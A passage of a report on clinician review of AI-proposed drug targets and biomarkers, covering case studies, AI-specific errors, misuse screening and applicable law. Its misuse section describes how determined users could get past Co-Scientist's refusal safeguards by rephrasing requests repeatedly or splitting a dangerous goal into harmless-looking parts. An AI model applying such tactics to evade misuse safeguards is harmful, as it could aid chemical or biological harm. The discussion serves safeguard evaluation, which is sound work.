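| Where else does the target act? | Maps of gene and protein activity in healthy tissue | A small amount of a protein can be essential |
| What happens to people or animals that lack it? | Inherited variants, mice without the gene | Lacking a protein from conception differs from blocking it in an adult |
| What did earlier drugs against it do? | Labels, trial reports, laboratory compounds | The harm may have come from another protein |
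| Which patients are vulnerable? | Clinical experience, data on drug reactions | Trials often exclude these patients |

Immune cells throughout the body make TNF, a protein that drives inflammation in rheumatoid arthritis, so a reviewer would expect drugs that block it to have effects far from the joints. In 1995, JoAnne Flynn and colleagues reported that mice without a working TNF receptor soon died of tuberculosis. An infectious disease specialist could have inferred from that result that people who unknowingly carry dormant tuberculosis would be vulnerable. In 2001, Joseph Keane and colleagues described 70 cases of tuberculosis in patients who had taken infliximab, a TNF blocker. Doctors now test for dormant infection before they prescribe these drugs, which remain a standard treatment. The mouse result justified that precaution, but rejecting the target because of it would have been a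 mistake.

The effects of lacking a target protein are easiest to study in mice. *Safety Considerations in the Development of Hippo Pathway Inhibitors in Cancers* reports that mice without Yap, Tead1 or Tead4, three proteins in a pathway that controls growth, die as embryos. This is a reason for caution, but an adult may be able to do without a protein that an embryo needs. Adults who have lacked the protein all their lives provide better evidence, and they are more common in communities where parents are often related to each other. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 44,028 British South Asians* compared such people with non-carriers of the same sex and ancestry and of similar age and body mass index. It is reassuring if a few of these adults are healthy, but a rare harm could easily go unseen in such a small group.

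The Hippo review also warns that many published laboratory compounds are of doubtful quality, so researchers may attribute harm to the target when the compound caused it in some other way. A compound can also distort a test of whether a target works, as PFI-3 may have done for Peltz's liver target.

Reviewers should also ask how quickly a doctor could stop the drug's effect. *Considerations in the Preclinical Assessment of the Safety of Antisense Oligonucleotides* points out that on-target toxicity includes too much of the intended effect, such as dangerously low blood sugar from a diabetes drug. Antisense drugs, which silence a gene's message, can take weeks or months to wear off, so a target that is acceptable for a daily pill may be too risky for an antisense drug.

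Inherited variants can also alter how patients react to a drug. *Open Targets Platform* describes how the public database now shows these variants alongside known safety events for each target. Searching a single database is rarely enough, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined nine databases in *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* and found that 97.9% of the links between proteins and traits appeared in only one of them.

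### How well genetics predicts side effects

Nguyen, Born and colleagues (2019), in *Phenotypes associated with genes encoding drug targets*, tested the genetic part of the assessment on 1,819 non-cancer drugs. They sorted the drugs' side effects in clinical trials into 21 categories, mostly organ systems, and checked whether variants in the target's gene affected the same organ system. Side effects appeared in 30.0% of the organ systems with such genetic evidence and 19.2% of those without it.

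| Organ system | Side effects with genetic evidence | Side effects without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hormonal | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Mental | 37.3% | 20.2% |
| Heart | 45.2% | 30.1% |
| Liver and bile ducts | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Gut | 36.0% | 35.8% |

The differences for the liver and gut could easily be due to chance. That is a serious gap, because liver damage is one of the most common reasons for abandoning a drug.

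For an average drug in the study, a reviewer would see genetic flags in 4.6 of the 21 categories. Side effects occurred in 1.4 of the flagged categories and 3.1 of the unflagged ones. Genetics therefore flagged only about 30% of the categories where side effects occurred, and about two-thirds of the flagged categories had no side effects. Some of the apparent success of genetics also comes from knowing what the drug is meant to treat. When Nguyen and colleagues predicted heart side effects for drugs not meant to treat the heart, adding genetics to their other information raised the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.70.

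Minikel, Nelson and Petukhova (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, looked at specific side effects instead of whole organ systems. Across 567 approved drugs, the odds of a side effect were twice as high when the target's gene was linked to a trait very similar to that side effect. The evidence was most useful for the heart and blood vessels. Of 40 drugs that act on proteins genetically linked to a fast heartbeat, 31 have it listed as a side effect. Most specific side effects are so rare that doubling the odds still leaves them unlikely.

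Minikel and colleagues also found that drugs with genetic support for their main use had about as many side effects as other drugs. A reviewer should therefore not count genetic support as evidence of safety. The study covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out targets whose toxicity ended a project early, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to recognise.

Both studies tested databases, whereas a reviewer can combine genetics with animal results and what they remember of earlier drugs. Evidence on how well these fuller assessments predict toxicity is much harder to find. Three well-documented disasters, none involving AI, give some idea of what experts could have foreseen.

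### TGN1412 and the limits of animal tests

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells. A T cell normally needs two signals before it attacks, one from its own receptor and one from CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells without the first signal. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would mainly stimulate the regulatory T cells that reduce inflammation, as a similar antibody had done in rats.

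On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive the drug TGN1412. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill within a day, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, though one later lost parts of his fingers and toes.

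The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Monkeys were a poor guide to the human response. In 2010, David Eastwood and colleagues reported that one group of T cells carries CD28 in humans but not in these monkeys. Laboratory tests on human blood cells had also failed to reveal the danger, because the antibody provoked a strong reaction only when fixed to a surface.

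A reviewer in 2005 could not have known about the missing CD28. But a transplant doctor would have known about muromonab, an antibody that also activates T cells and had been in use since the 1980s. It often caused fever, low blood pressure and breathing trouble after the first dose, because the activated cells released inflammatory proteins called cytokines. So muromonab, which targets a neighbouring protein, had already shown the kind of harm to expect, though not its severity.

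That knowledge justified a tiny first dose and a long wait between volunteers, but the men received their infusions about ten minutes apart. The British government's expert group later calculated that the dose would have occupied about 90% of the CD28 on the volunteers' T cells, and recommended starting such drugs at the lowest dose likely to have any effect. Years later, another company gave volunteers the same antibody at a starting dose a thousand times smaller, without a cytokine storm. Strongly activating CD28 was therefore dangerous, but a good reviewer would have approved laboratory work rather than reject the target, and attached a warning about cytokines for whoever set the first human dose.

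### Semagacestat and a target with strong support

Eli Lilly's drug semagacestat blocked gamma-secretase, an enzyme that helps make amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The target looked excellent because most experts thought amyloid drove the disease. It also had the strongest kind of genetic support, since inherited faults in presenilin, the part of the enzyme that cuts, cause Alzheimer's in middle age.

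*A Phase 3 Trial of Semagacestat for Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* (Rachelle Doody and colleagues, 2013) covers 1,537 patients who took one of two doses of the drug or a placebo. Lilly stopped the treatment in 2010 after an early look at the data. Patients on the higher dose lost 12.6 points on a scale of everyday abilities, compared with 9.0 for those on placebo. Their scores on a test of memory and thinking also fell further, although that difference could have been due to chance. Patients on the drug had more skin cancers and infections and lost more weight.

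Reviewers could have predicted the skin problems. Gamma-secretase also cuts Notch, a protein that controls what cells in the skin, gut and immune system become. By 2003, researchers had reported skin tumours in mice that lacked either presenilin or Notch in the skin. A dermatologist who read those papers would have asked for regular skin checks.

In 2004, Carlos Saura and colleagues switched off both presenilin genes in the forebrains of mice. The mice developed memory problems and later lost brain cells. In 2007, the year before the large trials began, Jie Shen and Raymond Kelleher argued that the inherited mutations cause Alzheimer's partly by weakening presenilin. If so, blocking the enzyme could make patients worse.

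These findings did not prove that the drug would do harm. The mice had lost the enzyme's activity completely, while semagacestat reduced it for part of each day. Most specialists also found the case for amyloid more convincing, so counting how many experts supported the target would not have helped. But a reviewer who asked whether a drug should increase or decrease the target's activity would have found real disagreement among experts. Human trials had lasted only about 14 weeks, too short to reveal a slow decline, so the sensible response in 2007 was a longer and smaller trial with frequent memory tests.

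### Irregular heartbeats as a biomarker

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, believing they prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Some doctors thought giving patients a placebo was unethical, and the trial's planners originally chose a statistical test that could detect only benefit.

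CAST first gave each patient a drug openly and continued only with those whose extra beats it suppressed. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Debra Echt and colleagues (1991) report that over the next ten months, on average, 63 of the 755 patients who stayed on a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though the biomarker had improved in every patient.

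A reviewer at the time could have known that these drugs sometimes cause the arrhythmias they are meant to treat. *Aggravation and provocation of ventricular arrhythmias by antiarrhythmic drugs* (Velebit et al., 1982) had reported that such drugs worsened patients' arrhythmias in 11% of tests. No trial had shown that suppressing extra beats saved lives. The trial was necessary because the reviewer could not have known whether the drugs did more harm than good, or how many patients would die.

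Today's databases would give a clearer warning. Encainide and flecainide block a channel encoded by SCN5A, which Minikel and colleagues list among the genes linked to abnormal heart rhythms. Scientists had not yet identified the gene when CAST began. Even now, a reviewer would probably find the link unsurprising, since it is also the reason to target the channel. The more useful objection concerns context of use. Extra beats were a good prognostic biomarker, but doctors had treated a reduction in them as proof of benefit, as Pfizer and Roche later did with a rise in HDL cholesterol.

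### Errors specific to AI proposals

An AI system can make the mistakes that human experts made in these cases, and some of its own. The best known is the invented citation, which is now fairly easy to catch because software can check whether a paper exists. CoDaS, for example, has components that check its references and compare its claims with the papers it retrieves.

A misread citation is more dangerous. Suppose a proposal states that mice without a protein are healthy, but cites a real paper in which the mice lacked it only in the liver. The reference passes an automated check, and the reviewer treats the most important safety question as answered. Someone has to open the paper and check which mice the researchers used. Gottweis and colleagues hope to build agents that trace each claim to a specific figure or piece of data, which would make this much quicker. They also warn that Co-Scientist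 can repeat errors from unreliable papers. Its limited access to negative results is especially harmful for safety review, since companies often abandon a toxic target without publishing anything.

A fluent explanation can hide such gaps. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that KOSMOS put together a persuasive explanation from known biology for the radiation hypothesis that failed their audit. They also suggest that its 12-gene signature for prostate cancer may largely measure how fast cells divide. An AI system can thus present a familiar signal as a new one, and a doctor might order a test that adds little to the pathologist's report.

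Biomarkers can also reflect a patient's treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma would have died. The researchers found the rule because the model was simple enough to read, and any chest physician would have recognised the mistake.

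A similar problem could affect CoDaS's index for insulin resistance, which divides daily steps by resting heart rate. Beta-blockers, common drugs for high blood pressure, slow the heart, so they would raise the index and make a patient look fitter, even though some older beta-blockers slightly worsen insulin resistance. CoDaS adjusts for demographics and earlier biomarkers, but these would not necessarily show who takes beta-blockers, whereas a family doctor would probably think of the problem quickly.

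Age causes similar errors. The levels of many blood proteins change as people get older, and most diseases become more common, so a program that compares older patients with younger healthy volunteers will find many false biomarkers. Adjusting for age removes much of the problem if the two groups' ages overlap. If they hardly overlap, no calculation can separate the effects of the disease from those of ageing, and the reviewer should ask for different volunteers.

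Even an established biomarker can fail in one population. HbA1c, the standard blood test for diabetes, depends on how long red blood cells live. An inherited variant common in people of African descent shortens the cells' lifespan, which lowers the result. Eleanor Wheeler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that screening with HbA1c alone would miss diabetes in about 650,000 African American adults. A program trained mainly on people of European descent could not detect this problem, and clinicians may miss it too if all their patients come from one population.

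The number of proposals creates a further risk. At the rates in Nguyen and colleagues' data, genetic evidence would produce about 460 warnings for 100 targets, and more than 300 of them would be false alarms. At ten minutes per warning, review would take 77 hours. Broader lists would produce even more warnings. Liu and colleagues' full list contains 11,713 proteins with possible safety concerns, more than half of the proteins that human genes encode. They intended it for checking a molecule's unintended effects, and they offer a core list of 500, but a tool that applied the full list to new targets would flag most of them.

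Doctors already face this problem with prescribing software. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the overrides were correct because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but people who dismiss alerts all day will eventually dismiss one that matters. *Scientific slop* suggests that scientists may increasingly become approvers of machine-generated research cycles. If so, a laboratory should limit the number of proposals per reviewer, even if the program can supply many more. It should also not rely on the developers' evaluations to find these problems, because their assessment of safety and the traceability of evidence is patchy, as Fan and colleagues found for clinician oversight.

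### Treatments that patients never get

A reviewer who approves a harmful target may eventually learn of the mistake, because trials have to report deaths and injuries. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a target, the patients who would have benefited stay ill or die of their disease, and nobody connects this to the rejection.

Drug companies nearly abandoned statins over a safety concern. In 1980, the Japanese company Sankyo stopped developing compactin, the first statin, after dogs on very high doses appeared to develop lymphoma. When Merck heard about this, it suspended trials of its own statin, lovastatin. From 1982, a few physicians obtained lovastatin for patients with dangerously high inherited cholesterol, and the good results helped to persuade Merck to resume. American regulators approved the drug in 1987. The physicians' knowledge mattered because they could see that these patients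 faced a far greater risk from their cholesterol than from a cancer that had appeared only in dogs.

A strict target safety assessment would have counted against statins. Mice without HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block, die as embryos. Researchers reported this in 2003, when millions of people were already taking the drugs.

A false rejection can do as much harm as a drug disaster. In a trial of 4,444 heart patients reported in 1994, 182 people died on simvastatin and 256 on placebo. If fear of lymphoma had ended all work on statins, those 74 additional deaths would have looked like ordinary heart disease. The drugs tested in CAST caused roughly 37 extra deaths among the patients who took them, which changed medical practice within months.

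Reviewers have a personal reason to be too strict, because they can be embarrassed by approving a harmful proposal but not by rejecting a safe one. A laboratory can correct for this by requiring reviewers who reject a proposal on safety grounds to name the harm, the patients at risk, and an experiment that would show whether the fear is justified. For a lethal disease with no treatment, they should also explain why the risk would be worse than the disease.

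### Misuse

A safety assessment explains what goes wrong when a target stops working, and that knowledge can help someone who wants to cause harm. Clinicians train to ask whether a treatment would help the patient, and few have learned to judge what a hostile reader could do with a proposal. Drug developers can overlook this too. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) admitted that they had worked on drug discovery software for years without seriously considering its misuse. Biosafety committees and people with security training should therefore screen proposals for misuse, and a clinician's approval should not count as clearance.

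Co-Scientist's Reflection agent includes a preliminary check on safety and ethics in its first quick review. The system's developers also tested whether it would reject dangerous requests, using 1,200 adversarial research goals across 40 topics. They reported in 2025 that it had passed every check, but called the analysis preliminary.

With no failures in 1,200 attempts, the true failure rate for similar requests is probably below 0.25%. That is a good result against careless users, but a determined user can rephrase a request many times. At a failure rate of 0.25%, 300 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success. A determined user could also split a dangerous goal into parts that look harmless, or invent a kind of request the developers did not anticipate. A complete test would also count how many legitimate goals the system refuses, because researchers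 who study dangerous infections need to ask about them.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced the tool for individual researchers, reports further evaluations, which it describes as independent, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The developers used the findings to build classifiers that flag unethical goals and help keep unsafe information out of the answers. The announcement gives no results, so outsiders cannot judge how well the classifiers work.

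Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though the statement about uplift runs against its interest. That statement implies that safety depends a good deal on the safeguards, so a laboratory that builds a discovery program on a powerful model should check that they still work inside the program.

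### How much safety early review adds

Supporters of early review argue that it can find harms that later tests would miss. Toxicologists had tested TGN1412 in monkeys and regulators had approved the trial, but six men nearly died. A doctor who remembered muromonab had relevant knowledge that the monkey tests could not provide. Early review also spares animals and volunteers from experiments on hopeless targets. Google DeepMind tells Co-Scientist's users that they are responsible for any decisions based on its output, so it leaves this review to them.

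Critics reply that later stages provide most of the protection, and that an early approval mainly gives everyone false confidence. Harry Olson and colleagues (2000), in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people and found that animal studies had shown matching toxicity in 71% of cases. Early trials are also fairly safe. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2015) counted 34 serious adverse events and no deaths among 11,028 healthy volunteers in 394 of Pfizer's trials. Experts had endorsed the ideas behind CAST and the semagacestat trial, and the people monitoring the results discovered the harm.

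Short trials in healthy volunteers provide little evidence about drugs that take months to harm sick people, and in CAST the drugs killed dozens of patients before investigators detected the harm. However, muromonab's side effects were already known in 2006, so knowledgeable people must have been able to raise the objection, and either did not raise it or failed to get the dose changed.

Rough arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 100 proposed targets include 10 that would seriously harm patients and 5 safe ones that would lead to good treatments. Suppose also that reviewers flag and reject 30% of the harmful targets and 20% of the safe ones, which is about how genetics performed for Nguyen and colleagues.

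| | Later tests catch 90% of harmful targets | Later tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful targets reaching patients without review | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful targets reaching patients with review | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Good treatments lost to review | 1 | 1 |

If later tests are good, review prevents 0.3 harmful drugs but loses one good drug, which is not worthwhile for most diseases. If later tests are poor, review prevents 1.5 harmful drugs and may well be worthwhile. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers and later tests miss targets independently of each other. Review is more useful if reviewers are especially good at noticing problems that animal studies miss, and less useful if both overlook the same problems.

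The trade-off improves greatly if a flag leads to an extra test or precaution, because the laboratory then keeps nearly all of the good treatments and toxicologists learn where to look. TNF blockers stayed in use because doctors screened patients for tuberculosis, and semagacestat's developers could have used a similar warning about memory to plan a smaller trial. This answers much of the critics' case, but only if the warnings reach the people who run the later tests. A file marked "approved by clinicians" that omits the reviewers' doubts could make those people less careful.

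A laboratory could measure that effect directly by giving two groups of toxicologists the same file on a target, telling only one group that clinicians had approved the target, and comparing the safety tests each group requests.

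## Laws and committees that apply before the first experiment

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires a clinician to approve an AI-proposed target or biomarker before its first laboratory experiment. Drug regulators let the developer decide whether to seek a clinician's approval. Some experiments need a committee's approval because they involve animals, hazardous biological material or people, regardless of whether a person or a program had the idea.

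### What drug regulators cover

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for those decisions, but excludes drug discovery. It advises companies to define the question the model answers, assess the risk of a wrong answer, and test the model in proportion to that risk.

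The guidance would not bind anyone even if it did cover discovery, because it contains only recommendations. The FDA drug centre's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still lists it as a draft. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI electronic safety report submissions and more* reports that AI is among the topics on the centre's 2026 agenda of 85 planned documents. The timing is hard to predict. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI work. In November, the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order.

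The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers drug discovery in a single paragraph. It says that AI in discovery may have low regulatory impact if poor performance would affect only the developer. If the results become part of the evidence for a regulator, the developer should follow the principles for non-clinical work and review its models and datasets for ethical problems and bias, including bias against people with less common genetic variants. The developer does this review itself, and the paper does not recommend involving a clinician.

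When a company runs the first experiment, it does not know whether the result will appear in an application to a regulator, which might be ten years away. It should therefore keep records of its review from the start, since they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

The FDA and EMA also jointly wrote ten short principles. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies them to AI that generates or analyses evidence in the non-clinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing phases, but does not list discovery. The fifth principle is to have expertise in both the AI technology and its context of use. For a target-ranking program, a company could meet this principle with a computer scientist and a biologist.

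These principles are not formal industry guidance, as the law firm McGuireWoods notes. The agencies present them as a foundation for developing good practice and attach no penalties to them. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a client alert, nevertheless treats two of them as making well-documented, suitable data mandatory.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if they are developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A program built only to rank drug targets should qualify, but a general chatbot would not, because its developer offers it for many other purposes and so still has duties under the Act. However, the Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or are part of certain medical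 devices, and it does not list choosing drug targets as a high-risk use. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) likewise concludes that most uses of AI in the life cycle of a medicine fall outside the high-risk rules.

The research exemption can end when the use changes. If a company sold CoDaS's sleep measurements to clinics as a test for depression, it would no longer be using the software only for research, and medical device law would probably apply too.

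### Committees that can stop an experiment

Three kinds of committee can stop an experiment before it starts.

| Committee | What triggers review | What it examines | Does it judge the target's merit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal ethics committee | Experiments on live vertebrates, with exceptions | Suffering, number of animals, alternatives | Very little in the US, more in the EU |
| Institutional biosafety committee | Many experiments with engineered genetic material | Containment and the safety of staff and the public | No |
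| Research ethics board | Research on living people or their identifiable tissue or data | Risks, consent, privacy, study design | Only indirectly |

**Animals.** The US Animal Welfare Act does not cover rats and mice bred for research, the animals most likely to be used in a first test of a target. A separate Public Health Service policy covers all vertebrates, but only in work that the NIH or the service's other agencies fund. A private company could therefore test a target in mice without any federal duty to consult a committee, although many companies consult one voluntarily.

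Under the Public Health Service policy, the committee needs at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist who has worked with animals, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The policy does not require a physician. The NIH's animal welfare office tells committees that the funder's reviewers are mainly responsible for judging scientific merit, though committees must still consider whether the work is relevant to health or knowledge.

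EU law goes further. Under Directive 2010/63, a public authority must evaluate each project's objectives and predicted scientific benefits, and weigh the expected benefit against the harm to the animals, before approving it. Of these laws, the directive comes closest to requiring a review of the target. The authority must consider expertise in the relevant science, experimental design and veterinary practice, but the directive does not mention clinicians. An authority could reasonably approve a project on a target with a good mechanism even if no doctor would want to use a drug aimed at it.

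**Engineered genes and dangerous organisms.** Institutions that receive NIH money for research with engineered genetic material must follow the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Some local governments, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, apply the same rules to private companies. The guidelines require a biosafety committee of at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee checks how dangerous the material is and whether the laboratory can contain it. An experiment on a gene with no plausible link to any disease would pass if the laboratory handled the material safely.

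In May 2025, a US executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a disease-causing organism or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. The order also gave officials 120 days to replace the existing oversight policy, but they missed the September 2025 deadline, so a laboratory planning such work should ask its funder which rules now apply. A separate federal law requires laboratories to register with the government before they possess certain listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work.

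Very few target experiments come near these limits, because most alter human genes in ordinary cells. Antiviral research is the main exception. Developers often grow a virus with a drug to see whether the virus becomes resistant, and the order's definition includes some experiments that make an agent resistant to useful treatments. An infectious disease specialist who endorses a viral target should warn the team about this early.

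**People, tissue and data.** In the US, a federal regulation called the Common Rule requires an institutional review board (a research ethics board) to approve most federally funded research on people. The FDA has similar rules for tests of drugs and medical devices. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution, but the Common Rule doesn't require any of them to be a doctor.

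The board must find that the study's design is sound and that its risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. It can therefore reject a study that is too small to answer its question. But under the same rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the results among the risks. The possibility that clinics might one day adopt a misleading biomarker and treat the wrong patients is therefore largely outside the board's job.

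Under the Common Rule, research on leftover tissue and existing records usually doesn't need review by an institutional review board if the researchers cannot identify the patients. The FDA is stricter about diagnostic tests. If a company tests a new diagnostic device on someone's tissue, that person can count as a research subject even if the sample carries no name. EU data protection law can cover coded health records if the researchers have a realistic way to identify the patients.

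The 2024 version of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, a statement of ethical principles that many boards follow, calls for supervision by a qualified "physician or other researcher", so a scientist can supervise instead of a clinician. Clinicians have a firm role only in drug trials, where international standards make a physician, or sometimes another health professional, responsible for participants' medical care. These trials usually begin after the developer has spent years working on the target.

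Funders' reviewers do judge whether a target is worth studying, but a laboratory with other funding can go ahead without their approval. Since September 2025, the NIH has refused to consider applications that AI substantially developed. A laboratory therefore could not submit unchanged one of the Specific Aims pages that Co-Scientist wrote for the nine oncologists, even if they rated it highly.

### A kidney gene and a sleep biomarker

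Suppose a program proposes a gene as a target for kidney disease, and an American university laboratory wants to reduce the gene's activity in kidney cells. The laboratory buys an established cell line from a commercial supplier. No living person can be identified from the purchase, so the ethics board has nothing to review. The experiment also uses no animals.

The laboratory could use short synthetic strands of RNA that block the gene's message for a few days. The NIH Guidelines exempt these strands because they cannot copy themselves or become part of the cells' DNA. Unless the university has stricter rules, a student could order the RNA the same day they read the program's list.

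To make the change permanent, the laboratory would usually use a modified virus to carry the instructions into the cells. The biosafety committee would normally have to register the experiment and, for some designs, approve it before work began. It would ask whether the virus could still reproduce and how staff would avoid infecting themselves. In the EU, the law on genetically modified micro-organisms also covers animal cells in culture, so a permanent change would require a risk assessment. None of these steps would establish whether the gene matters in kidney disease.

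The second candidate is CoDaS's leading biomarker for depression, night-to-night variation in sleep duration. Suppose a hospital wants to recruit 300 new patients, give each a smartwatch for a month and compare the results with a depression questionnaire. The physical risk is tiny, but the hospital needs approval from its ethics board if the study has federal money or if the hospital applies the federal rules to all its research, as is common.

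The board would ask what the consent form says, who could see the watch data, and what the researchers would do if someone's answers suggested severe depression. A psychiatrist could answer the last question much better than a data scientist, and the board can invite a psychiatrist to advise it.

Because the risk is so low, the study may qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or one experienced member can approve it alone, but only the full board can reject it. By contrast, when a gate requires two reviewers to approve each candidate, either one can block it. Expedited review makes sense for a low-risk study, but it is not designed to filter out weak ideas.

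The board's main task is to protect the 300 participants, so it could properly approve the sleep study even if every psychiatrist at the hospital thought the biomarker useless in practice. The kidney gene might be a much worse proposal and still face no review, because a failed experiment in a dish would hurt nobody.

If another hospital already had suitable data without names, the researchers could often test the sleep biomarker on those first and avoid recruiting anyone. This would be cheaper and would spare people an unnecessary study if the association turned out to be false. A good internal reviewer should ask about existing data before the proposal reaches the board.

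### VITAL and voluntary practice

Since the law requires so little, companies decide for themselves how to check AI systems. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) is a framework by staff at AstraZeneca, the research contractor IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA, with an academic co-author. They reviewed 113 sources and interviewed 18 experts. The framework covers developing drugs and running clinical trials. Its four worked examples are analysing a disease and its existing treatments, choosing trial sites, rescuing slow recruitment and comparing trial designs. None involves choosing a target, so VITAL is not evidence that these companies require clinicians to approve targets.

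The framework gives each AI system a risk score:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

A runs from 1 for a system that only retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers rise when an action is hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. A score from 5 up to 10 is "moderate" and one from 10 up to 20 is "high". Higher scores call for more testing and better records.

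The formula could be adapted to target discovery. A program that recommends targets for a person to choose from might score 5 × 1 × 1.5 × 1.25, or about 9.4, if its reasoning is hard to follow and it affects patients only indirectly. If it also planned and ran the experiments, it might score 8 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.25, or about 18.8. The higher score fits the intuition that a program needs closer supervision when it can act on its own ranking. But Burugupalli and colleagues describe the values as illustrative, and when they tried smaller multipliers, three of their four examples dropped into a lower risk category.

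Burugupalli and colleagues' treatment of human review is more useful for target selection than the score. A company has to assess the risk before counting any human reviewer as a safeguard, and then test whether the review works. They regard oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A clinician who sees a polished summary but not the discarded evidence lacks information, and one whose objections the team can ignore lacks authority. A clinician consulted after the robots have started lacks time. A laboratory could check its approval process against these three conditions in an afternoon.

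### Should an expert have to sign off?

One argument for requiring clinician review by law is that, without it, nobody outside the laboratory may ask whether a target makes medical sense until the developer wants to test a drug in people. A named reviewer would also give later investigators someone to question. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls review by a qualified person the legal backstop for AI-generated evidence. But the firm is mostly concerned with evidence that reaches regulators, patent offices and courts, and a list of genes for a cell experiment may never reach any of them.

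Automated laboratories strengthen the case for a legal requirement, because a program that controls robots could test hundreds of candidates without anyone judging whether they are worth testing. The law would force the program's owner to make it stop for human review.

The drug industry's main objection is that regulators should not be involved at this stage. EFPIA's *Position on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle*, from the European industry's trade association, argues that uses of AI fall outside the EMA's remit if they don't affect a medicine's balance of benefits and risks or regulators' decisions. The industry has an interest in lighter rules, but its argument is good for cell experiments, because a failed $1,400 test costs the developer only that amount.

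This argument is less convincing for the choice of target as a whole. Semagacestat's target greatly affected the balance of benefits and risks, because blocking gamma-secretase also disrupted Notch. But regulators and ethics boards could examine the drug before patients took it, and anyone required to sign off on the target years earlier would probably have believed in the amyloid theory.

A more serious objection is that a mandate would make a test of unknown accuracy legally binding. If reviewers approved 70% of valid candidates, as in the earlier example of a gate, the law would block the other 30%. A private laboratory can change its reviewers or test some of the candidates they reject, but a legal rule is much harder to correct.

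The rule would also be hard to apply, because a person and an AI can both contribute to choosing a target. Peltz chose the area of biology for the liver fibrosis work, and Co-Scientist named the proteins. A biologist might ask a chatbot for twenty genes and pick one that was already familiar. If only AI-proposed targets needed a signature, researchers would have a reason to describe the idea as their own. Requiring a signature for every target would avoid that problem but burden thousands of small academic experiments that have never caused trouble. People proposed raising HDL cholesterol and blocking gamma-secretase without help from AI, so a rule for AI proposals alone is hard to justify.

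A law requiring a doctor's signature would also have to define who counts as an expert. A lung specialist could say whether patients need another treatment for scarring but might know almost nothing about the protein TNIK. Requiring a specialist in each protein might leave nobody to sign, but if any doctor's signature were enough, many would sign without understanding the file.

On balance, the case for a compulsory sign-off before every first experiment is weak. Requiring one only before an AI-proposed target moves from cells to animals looks much more reasonable. Costs and possible harm rise at that point, and in the EU an authority already has to consider the project's likely benefits. The authority could ask a clinician who treats the disease for a short opinion, including reasons and any safety warnings. Funders could make the same request without new legislation, and could publish how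 often the clinicians' predictions came true.
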